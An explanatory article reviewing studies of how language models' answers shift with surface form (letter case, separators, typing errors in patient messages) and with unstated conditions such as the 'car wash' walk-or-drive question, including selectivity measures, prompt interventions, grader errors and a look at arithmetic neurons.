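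Surface form also helps a model predict text. A capital letter can distinguish the nationality "Polish" from the "polish" used on shoes. A word in capitals may be an acronym, a heading or shouting. A message with no capitals and several exclamation marks is more likely to come from a chat than from a medical journal, and different words will follow. A model that ignored these cues would have a higher loss. Form becomes a shortcut when it influences the model's answer to a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on it.

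### Capital letters and attention

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of the text they gave to 13 models, four of which also process images. They measured accuracy and attention. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much information a model draws from each of the other tokens when it processes a token. The weights add to 1, so extra attention to one token leaves less for the others.

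In each item of the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the researchers changed the case of the correct option. In SQuADv2, a reading test, they changed the case of the phrase in the passage that answered the question. The table shows two models' scores when the rest of the text kept its normal case. The SQuADv2 scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct phrase.

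| Model | Correct answer written in | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | SQuADv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Normal case | 39.1 | 88.0 | 62.6 |
| | CAPITALS | 40.9 | 88.9 | 63.9 |
| | aLtErNaTiNg case | 31.9 | 87.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Normal case | 29.6 | 72.7 | 63.2 |
| | CAPITALS | 44.2 | 83.8 | 64.3 |
| | aLtErNaTiNg case | 20.4 | 43.6 | 63.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, capitals raised the share of attention on the answer by about 2 percentage points, and alternating case raised it by 2.8. Yet capitals improved the model's average score by up to 1.85 points, while alternating case lowered it by up to 2.88. Among the text models, Llama-3.1-8B had both the largest gain in average score, 8.95 points with capitals, and the largest drop, 13.96 points when the answer was in alternating case and everything else in lower case.

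Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance. They think alternating case does harm because it distorts the word's meaning and takes too much attention away from the rest of the text. In one attention head of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on the answer rose by 18.9 points.

The researchers had put the correct answer in capitals, so the gains don't show that extra attention helped the models solve the problems. On the multiple-choice tests, a model could do well by choosing the option in capitals without using the question. Llama gained 14.6 and 11.1 points on those tests but only 1.1 on SQuADv2. Putting a wrong option in capitals would be a good control, since a model that simply followed the capitals would then lose accuracy.

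The losses may also have more than one explanation. With alternating case, Llama lost 29 points on ARC-Challenge but almost nothing on SQuADv2, so it could still find and copy a phrase written that way. On ARC-Challenge, it may have avoided the strange-looking option because correct answers rarely look like that. The alternating case may also have made the option harder to understand, which would matter less on SQuADv2 because copying a phrase requires less understanding than comparing it with other options.

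A word split into more tokens could receive more attention simply because each token can receive some. Dillitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on short sentences where changing the case did not change how the words were split. Alternating case still raised attention by 2.35 points, but capitals raised it by only 0.54.

Other results are less convincing. On a programming test, capitals raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved from 11.9% to 17.0%, but putting the whole prompt in lower case gave the same 17.0%. The researchers also gave the model 500 neutral sentences and asked which word had received its "primary focus". It named the target word in 12.6% of sentences with normal case, and in 93% when that word was in capitals and the rest in lower case. A person would probably also name the one word in capitals, so the answers need not reflect any knowledge of the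 model's own attention.

Letter case had almost no effect on the two text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B. Attention rose by at most 0.23 points, and average scores mostly changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning filters out the effect of letter case. However, these models scored only 6.8% and 0.9% on ARC-Challenge with normal text, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Something had evidently gone wrong with their answers, and such low scores could not fall much further.

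The attention results have a similar problem. The researchers measured attention before the model wrote its first token, so no reasoning had taken place. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the answers was also very low to begin with. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised it from 0.006 to 0.010, an increase of about two thirds, which is close to the 70% increase in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Separators and punctuation

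Researchers often put a few solved examples before a test question to show the model what kind of answer they expect. A line break usually separates the examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and question marks, and left the examples and questions unchanged. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

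| Model | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 52.0% (line break) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 60.2% (!) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 65.0% (!) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 80.2% (!) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 78.6% (@) |

The gap between the best and worst of the 30 separators ranged from 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B to 46 for GPT-4o, and the researchers could put any model at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator. Most separators, however, gave scores much closer to the average, with a standard deviation of between 4 and 9 points. The effect also depended on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Larger models were not always less sensitive to the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B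 and 40 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Earlier work had found even larger effects. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks.

A model can score low even when it has the knowledge to answer. With an odd separator, it may have failed to identify where the examples ended, or answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The line gave the model no common-sense knowledge, so much of the loss must have come from misinterpreting the prompt. The line also raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU by 14.2 points, but several other gains were under 4 points.

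The separator also affected how well a model used the examples. In one task, the model had to look up a word's matching value in the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention scores for the right entry were 25% higher with a line break than with a space. Models may have learned from ordinary text that a line break marks the end of an item, but that would not explain why an exclamation mark worked best for three of the five models on MMLU. Training a small Llama model further with randomly chosen separators did not help, possibly because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

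Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, used a much simpler task to examine wording and punctuation together. They asked seven models questions about sets of at most four members, such as whether {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". Across more than 60 million questions, they varied the brackets, the quotation marks, the order of the members and words such as "contain" or "include". They also wrote some questions as Python code.

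Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, so form rarely affected the answer. But Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain "the character sequence East" and got the same question wrong when Spades came before Clubs. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain this error.

The models shared few preferences. The most influential feature of the prompt differed from model to model, as did whether they did better with the set or the element first. In one large group of plainly worded questions, no phrasing gave perfect results on all seven models. If everyday text had taught all the models the same rule about punctuation, their errors should have been more alike.

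### Patient messages with typing errors

Sensitivity to form could do harm if a model gives medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested for this sensitivity using 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries generated by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They excluded conditions specific to one sex, such as ovarian cancer.

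The researchers altered each message in nine ways. A simple program added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all the letters to capitals or lower case. Llama-3-8B swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, or rewrote the message in hesitant or colourful language. Several changes imitated how particular groups of patients write. Typing errors and extra spaces, for example, represented people with limited English or little experience with computers.

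Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, the medical model Palmyra-Med, and two sizes of Llama 3. Llama-3-8B then classified each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

Models can give different advice when asked the same question twice, because they choose their words partly at random. So the researchers asked about the original messages again and measured how much more often the advice changed when they altered a message than when they repeated it unchanged. The table shows these increases, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home. The last column counts changes to home care that were wrong according to clinicians' answers, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

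| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
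| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every alteration changed the advice more often than repeating the unaltered question did. Colourful language had the largest effect. Typing errors also changed the advice, but the increase in changes to home care was too small to be statistically reliable. Advice about tests and referrals was more stable, and extra spaces had no reliable effect on how often it changed.

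MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. In the study, that figure is the increase in changed advice of any kind, and switches to recommending home care rose by about 5 points. The models' overall accuracy did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have offset the new mistakes. For patients, those corrections don't make up for the mistakes, because a needless appointment usually does less harm than staying at home with a serious illness.

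The effects were worse for women in several respects. When messages contained extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. For most alterations, advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women, and women more often received wrong advice not to go. Advice on managing at home was often less stable for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly advised to stay at home.

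These gaps remained after the researchers removed the patient's gender from the text. They had each model guess the gender from the remaining text and found similar gaps between the patients it labelled as men and those it labelled as women. The models may have inferred gender from writing style, since earlier research links hesitant and colourful language to female authors. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) offers more direct evidence that gender matters, because altering how open models represent it internally changed their predictions, including those of a patient's risk of depression.

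In a separate test with about 1,300 medical cases, the models had to name the disease. Seven of the alterations reduced accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points. The average loss was nearly the same in a conversation of several turns (7.6 points) as when the model read the case as a single description (7.5 points), although MIT News reports that the problem is more pronounced in conversation.

### Comparison with clinicians

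The models' behaviour would be less worrying if doctors changed their advice as often. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. It tested changes of gender and tone, but not typing errors or spaces. The students' decisions on the original and altered messages were more closely related than the models' decisions were.

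However, the measure they used, mutual information, is hard to interpret here. It measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one, and it can only be high if the answers vary from patient to patient. A model that advised every patient against managing at home would score zero, even though altering the messages never changed its answers. The models almost never recommended home care, whereas the students recommended it much more often, so the models' lower scores may partly reflect how little their advice varied.

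Form also affected the students in one respect. They recommended home care over 30% more often when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation and then summarised that conversation, while the models' advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, in which case the students were responding to missing information.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, between language models and ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. The correct answer for each case was the majority decision of three physicians who read the original text. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the physicians' average of 90.5%. With colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of change, although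 it is a reasoning model. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points.

A rewritten message might describe a slightly different illness, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In these cases, accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is not a fair comparison because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' decision did not change. The models' losses are more informative because they occurred where experienced doctors saw no reason for different advice.

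In this study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and changes of gender and tone often made this worse. *The Medium is the Message*, an earlier study, found that altered messages led to more advice to stay at home. The results may differ because the studies used different models, and because the earlier one classified advice from full replies to patients while the later one asked for a decision on each question. Models do not seem to consistently treat an emotional message as a sign of less serious illness. All five models in the later study date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

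### Noise, learned associations and reasonable inferences

A changed answer can reflect noise, a learned association with form, or a reasonable inference from it. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 messages, and six of its answers change when it is given the same messages again. When typing errors are added, 14 answers change. The extra eight changes are evidence that the errors affect the advice, but they don't explain why. If seven answers change to home care and seven to a clinic visit, the errors have made the model less stable without pushing it toward either option. If 13 change to home care and one to a clinic visit, the model has probably learned to associate typing errors with milder illness, or with writers who receive that kind of advice.

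Repeating a question only measures the noise from choosing words at random. A model that always chooses the most probable word can still react unpredictably to a bracket or a comma, as in the experiment with sets. The error recurs each time the question is repeated, but it does not follow from any general link between punctuation and the answer. The results for typing errors in patient messages look similar, since advice changed more often but changes to home care did not reliably increase. The response to capitals is better evidence of a learned association, because capitals on the answer raised average scores in all seven text models without reasoning training.

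Some reactions to form are reasonable. To make messages sound hesitant, *The MedPerturb Dataset* had Llama-3-8B add words such as "maybe", "possibly" and "kind of". Saying that you "maybe" have chest pain is different from saying that you have it, and a doctor could reasonably ask more questions. The colourful versions added words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound more severe. Gender can also be relevant, because many illnesses that affect both sexes are more common in one of them. Even spelling can matter, because sudden errors from someone who normally writes clearly may be a sign of confusion.

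Colourful language had the largest effect in the patient messages, but it is not the clearest evidence of a shortcut. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that the two versions of a message may not be medically equivalent, even when physicians' decisions stay the same. Extra spaces and lower-case letters had smaller effects, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for them to matter. They still changed the advice about managing at home 6 percentage points more often than asking again did.

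## The car wash question: an obvious cue against an unstated condition

Distance is relevant to whether someone should walk or drive, whereas extra spaces and capital letters carry no information about the right answer. "If it is close, walk" is a heuristic, a simple rule that is usually right. It becomes a shortcut when a model applies it to a trip where walking would defeat the purpose.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash too.

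Later that month, Wunderlich reported a larger test for Opper, a company that sells access to many models, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right. The usual reason given for walking was that it is easier over such a short distance and saves fuel.

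Some of the right answers were based on reasons unrelated to the need to bring the car. Perplexity's Sonar at first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten repeats, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5 chose to drive in seven of its ten repeats, but this measures how consistently one model was right, while the human figure is the share of people who were right on a single attempt. The question doesn't specify where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would work if the car were already there. Most readers will assume the car is at home, but a few of the wrong answers may come from this omission.

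### The distance sweep

A single question shows only whether a model answers correctly. To find out how much the distance and the need for the car each affect the decision, Li and colleagues varied the distance in questions to seven open-weight models. They added the word "Final:" after each question and scored each model by the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" as the next word. A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a score of 2.2 means that it is about nine times as probable.

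When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and used the same distances in comparison questions about going to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car.

The car wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee shop score, with a correlation between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. Needing the car lowered the curve by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and hardly change.

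| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Favours driving to the coffee shop from | Favours driving to the car wash from | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
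| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

The need for the car therefore had roughly the same effect as making the trip longer. Qwen3-8B favoured driving to a coffee shop at distances of 1 kilometre or more, and to a car wash at 200 metres or more. At 50 metres, the effect was too small to make the model favour driving.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to a car wash at every distance. But the need for the car shifted its score by 2.5, less than it shifted the scores of four models that got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, which also requires the car to be present, the shift averaged 0.5, and the model favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's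 test, it chose to drive to the car wash in only one of ten repeats.

The shift varied more than the averages suggest. For Qwen3-4B, it was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1. A high correlation cannot rule out such differences, because two curves can rise and fall together even if one is much flatter. A falling curve is not necessarily a mistake either, since someone who knows that the car must come along could still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 50 metres. The better evidence is that six of the curves start on the wrong side of zero and cross it only at a longer distance.

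With other cues, the condition often shifted the models' answers enough to make them correct. Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that did not offer the required service, and five of six models chose correctly at every price. When the question was how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six chose correctly at every distance. The curves with and without the condition were again correlated in both cases, so a model can be reliably right even if the condition is only one of several influences on its answer.

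In all these sweeps, the models had to choose without writing any reasoning first. The curves therefore show a model's initial preference, and a model that works through the question before choosing might answer differently.

### Selectivity

"Drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but a model might give it because driving seems the safer recommendation in general. To check, one can ask about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. A model that accounts for whether the car is needed should recommend walking.

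Li and colleagues call the action that the condition requires "constraint-heavy". In most of their questions it is also the more cautious choice, like driving. They define selectivity as the difference between two probabilities:

S = P(cautious action when the condition holds) − P(cautious action when it does not)

Suppose a test contains 100 questions in which the car is necessary and 100 matching questions in which it is not. A model that always says "drive" scores 100% on the first set, which is the only set most tests of this kind include. But it also says "drive" for every question in the second set, so S = 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. The table compares this model with three other invented models.

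| Invented model | Drives when the car is necessary | Drives when it is not | Ordinary score | S | Accuracy on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the condition | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Always drives | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always walks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Follows it imperfectly | 90% | 30% | 90% | 0.6 | 80% |

The last column equals (1 + S) / 2. The ordinary score is too high by half the difference between the two error rates:

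ordinary score − accuracy on both sets = ½ (over-application − missed conditions)

Over-application means choosing the cautious action when the condition does not hold. The model in the last row does this 30% of the time and misses the condition 10% of the time, so its ordinary score is 10 points too high.

An ordinary test of hidden conditions thus has its own shortcut, because the cautious action is always correct. The inference datasets had a similar flaw, which let a program score well without seeing the premise.

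S weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. A low S caused by over-application is therefore evidence that the model isn't following the condition, but the model's advice may still be useful.

### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common these failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions. In 142 of them, an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, suggests a choice that an unstated condition rules out. Fourteen models answered each question ten times in their own words, and another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

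The models answered 84.2% of these 142 questions correctly on average. They scored 61.5% when the condition was that an object must be at the destination, as with the car wash, compared with 82% to 93% on the four other types of condition. Llama 4 Scout scored lowest on the car wash type, at 29.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%.

The strength of the cue also mattered. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak cue. In the car wash example, the distance was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or about two miles. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker. The car has to be at the car wash in all three versions, so a model that relied only on that condition would have done equally well on each.

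HOB also included 141 versions without the condition. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, which suggests that they often favoured the cautious action by default. This is uncertain because the rewrites changed more than the condition. They differed from the originals by an average of ten words in length, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

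### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues wrote 100 new pairs for a stricter test, CORE-100, in which a small edit removes the condition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. In every pair, the two versions differ in length by at most two words.

Five trained raters judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the best action for each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. This left 100 of 141 candidate pairs. Ten models then answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled actions. A simple program extracted their choices, so no model had to grade the answers.

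| Model | Cautious action when the condition holds | Cautious action when it does not | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
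| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so the ordinary score was too high for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition but ranked only fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious action in both versions. GPT-5.4's ordinary score was 92%, but its accuracy on both versions together was 80.5%.

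These scores are still far from those of a model that always chooses the cautious action, which would have an S of 0. Even Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious action twice as often when the condition held as when it didn't. Most models clearly took the condition into account in most pairs, and their remaining errors were mainly in one direction.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is too small to be meaningful, because the uncertainty range for its score is 0.82 to 0.92. The human score is also too high, because the researchers used the raters' judgements to decide which pairs to keep, which removed many questions on which people disagreed. A new group of people would probably score lower.

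The next table gives the results by type of condition. The HOB column shows the average for its 14 models, and the other columns combine all ten models in CORE-100.

| Condition | Example | HOB accuracy | Cautious when it holds | Cautious when it does not | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be there | A car at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.72 |
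| Something must be in working order or valid | A car with a flat tyre is unfit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.78 |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| A step or time limit must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.72 |

The models over-applied all five types at fairly similar rates, but they missed one type far more often than the others. When someone wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 pairs where an object had to be present, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly only 47% of the time when that condition held. The original failure was therefore still common in some models when the researchers collected the answers in July 2026.

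Stating the condition helped the models that had been missing it. When the researchers added a relevant clause, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher than when they added an irrelevant clause about the colour of its cover. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points and Qwen3-32B gained 11. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra words. These models could use the condition when it was stated but often failed to supply it themselves. A related study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), found signals of the condition inside two open models, but those signals only weakly predicted the models' choices.

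### Prompts that seem to help

If a model can use the condition once someone mentions it, telling it to look for the condition might help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without an instruction, the model was wrong in all 20 attempts. When Jo asked it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Details about the car and where it was parked raised its accuracy to only 30%.

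The improvement did not always hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts when the same framework was the only instruction. When the framework was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one version and six of 20 with another. Four of those six correct answers did not include, in any wording the scoring program recognised, the condition that the car had to be there. Five other answers included the condition but did not recommend driving.

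Neither experiment included a question whose right answer was "walk", so an instruction that simply made the model more likely to say "drive" would have produced the same improvement. Li and colleagues therefore used their 100 pairs to test three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. They tried each instruction on four models, for 12 comparisons.

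Only one of the 12 estimates showed a statistically reliable improvement, and half were negative. The improvement came from breaking down the goal, which raised DeepSeek R1's S by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. Listing the necessary conditions hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 respected real ones, but it increased over-application by 4.9 points. This may be because a model that has just listed several conditions is more likely to find one that seems to apply.

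A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, did more harm. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 over-applied conditions 31 points more often, and its S fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where the condition held hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the harm.

The instruction to list conditions had seemed much more effective on HOB. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the gain came from versions without the condition. On questions where the condition held, its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

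One-sided scoring cannot explain all of the difference between the two tests, because on HOB GPT-5.4 improved both when the condition held (by 10.6 points) and when it did not (by 12.1 points). It may have failed to improve on CORE-100 because of the answer format. On HOB, the models gave free-form advice, whereas on CORE-100 they chose between two labelled actions, one of which already contained a hint to the solution. The instruction may have helped more when the model had to think of the options itself. Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement to any one difference between the tests. They used only one wording of each instruction, so other wordings might work better.

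### A grader that knew the condition

The grader can also distort the results. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 whose correctness they already knew. They first gave it the same scenario description for both versions of each pair, and this description included the hidden condition. GPT-5.4 correctly graded all 360 answers when the condition held, but when the condition was absent, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong.

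In the first test, GPT-5.4 applied the condition to questions where it did not hold, the same mistake the researchers wanted to detect in other models. Someone who relied on those grades would conclude that the models over-applied conditions almost every time. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and it graded all 480 responses correctly.

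This makes some other results harder to trust. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested four similar instructions on ten models and found that each increased over-application. The gap between accuracy with and without the condition widened by 28 to 65 points, far more than in most of the CORE-100 tests. But Qwen3-32B graded all the answers, and if its instructions included the condition, some of that increase could be a grading error.

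### Later models

Newer models often answer the original question correctly, especially if they reason first. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks tested consumer chat apps in May 2026 on a version with a car wash 100 feet away. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words, when thinking mode was off. When it was on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. Three Claude models also passed in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode. Horrocks ran each test only once, so some of these results could be luck.

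In two small, undated polls by Opper, eight later models all correctly chose to drive. The first poll covered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second, *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. In Opper's broader poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still recommended walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 recommended driving.

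By then, the question was famous and may have been in later models' training data. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question" while explaining why the car had to be there. This comment doesn't prove that it had memorised the answer, because a model could both recognise the puzzle and understand it. None of these polls asked about the gift card, which would be a useful check because a model that had only memorised "drive" would probably give that answer there too.

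For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 new requests with impossible assumptions rather than use the famous question. A request might, for example, ask for a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon and include many numbers to calculate with. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and the other ten models less often. The more numbers a request contained, the more often the models failed.

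Wu and colleagues kept revising the requests until a strong model failed on them, so these scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, scored 14.4% on this test. CORE-100 offers an action that works, while these requests require the model to reject the task without any hint that it can. Doing well on a forced choice may therefore be weak evidence that a model will object to a bad plan unprompted.

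Wu and colleagues also retested four models on cases in which the models had noticed the problem but made a plan anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the original task, the models answered correctly in over 90% of cases. This is good evidence that they knew the fact in those cases, but it doesn't show whether they knew it in the cases where they never noticed the problem, which were more common for ten of the 12 models tested.

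The researchers told some models to check whether a task was possible, and those models' scores rose. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that also started objecting to sensible requests would not have lost points.

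## Arithmetic done one way and explained another

The car wash experiments altered a question and recorded how the answer changed. This shows what an answer depends on, but not how the model worked it out. For short sums, researchers have traced part of the calculation inside the model and can compare it with the model's explanation.

### Finding the neurons behind a sum

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, such as adding in columns, or recall memorized answers. They studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama-3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens, and the model must produce 158 as the next token, without writing any steps.

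A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes a single number, its activation. To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers ran it on a second sum, such as 21 + 17, and saved the activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68 again, but replaced the activations of one part with those from the other sum. If that part matters, the model should move away from 158 and towards 38. They measured the effect as

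E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the replacement, and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, so E is 1.5. E is 0 for a part with no influence.

A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. To answer correctly, the model needed the real activations of only 200 neurons in each layer of that half, about 1.5% of the total. The researchers could replace the rest with average values.

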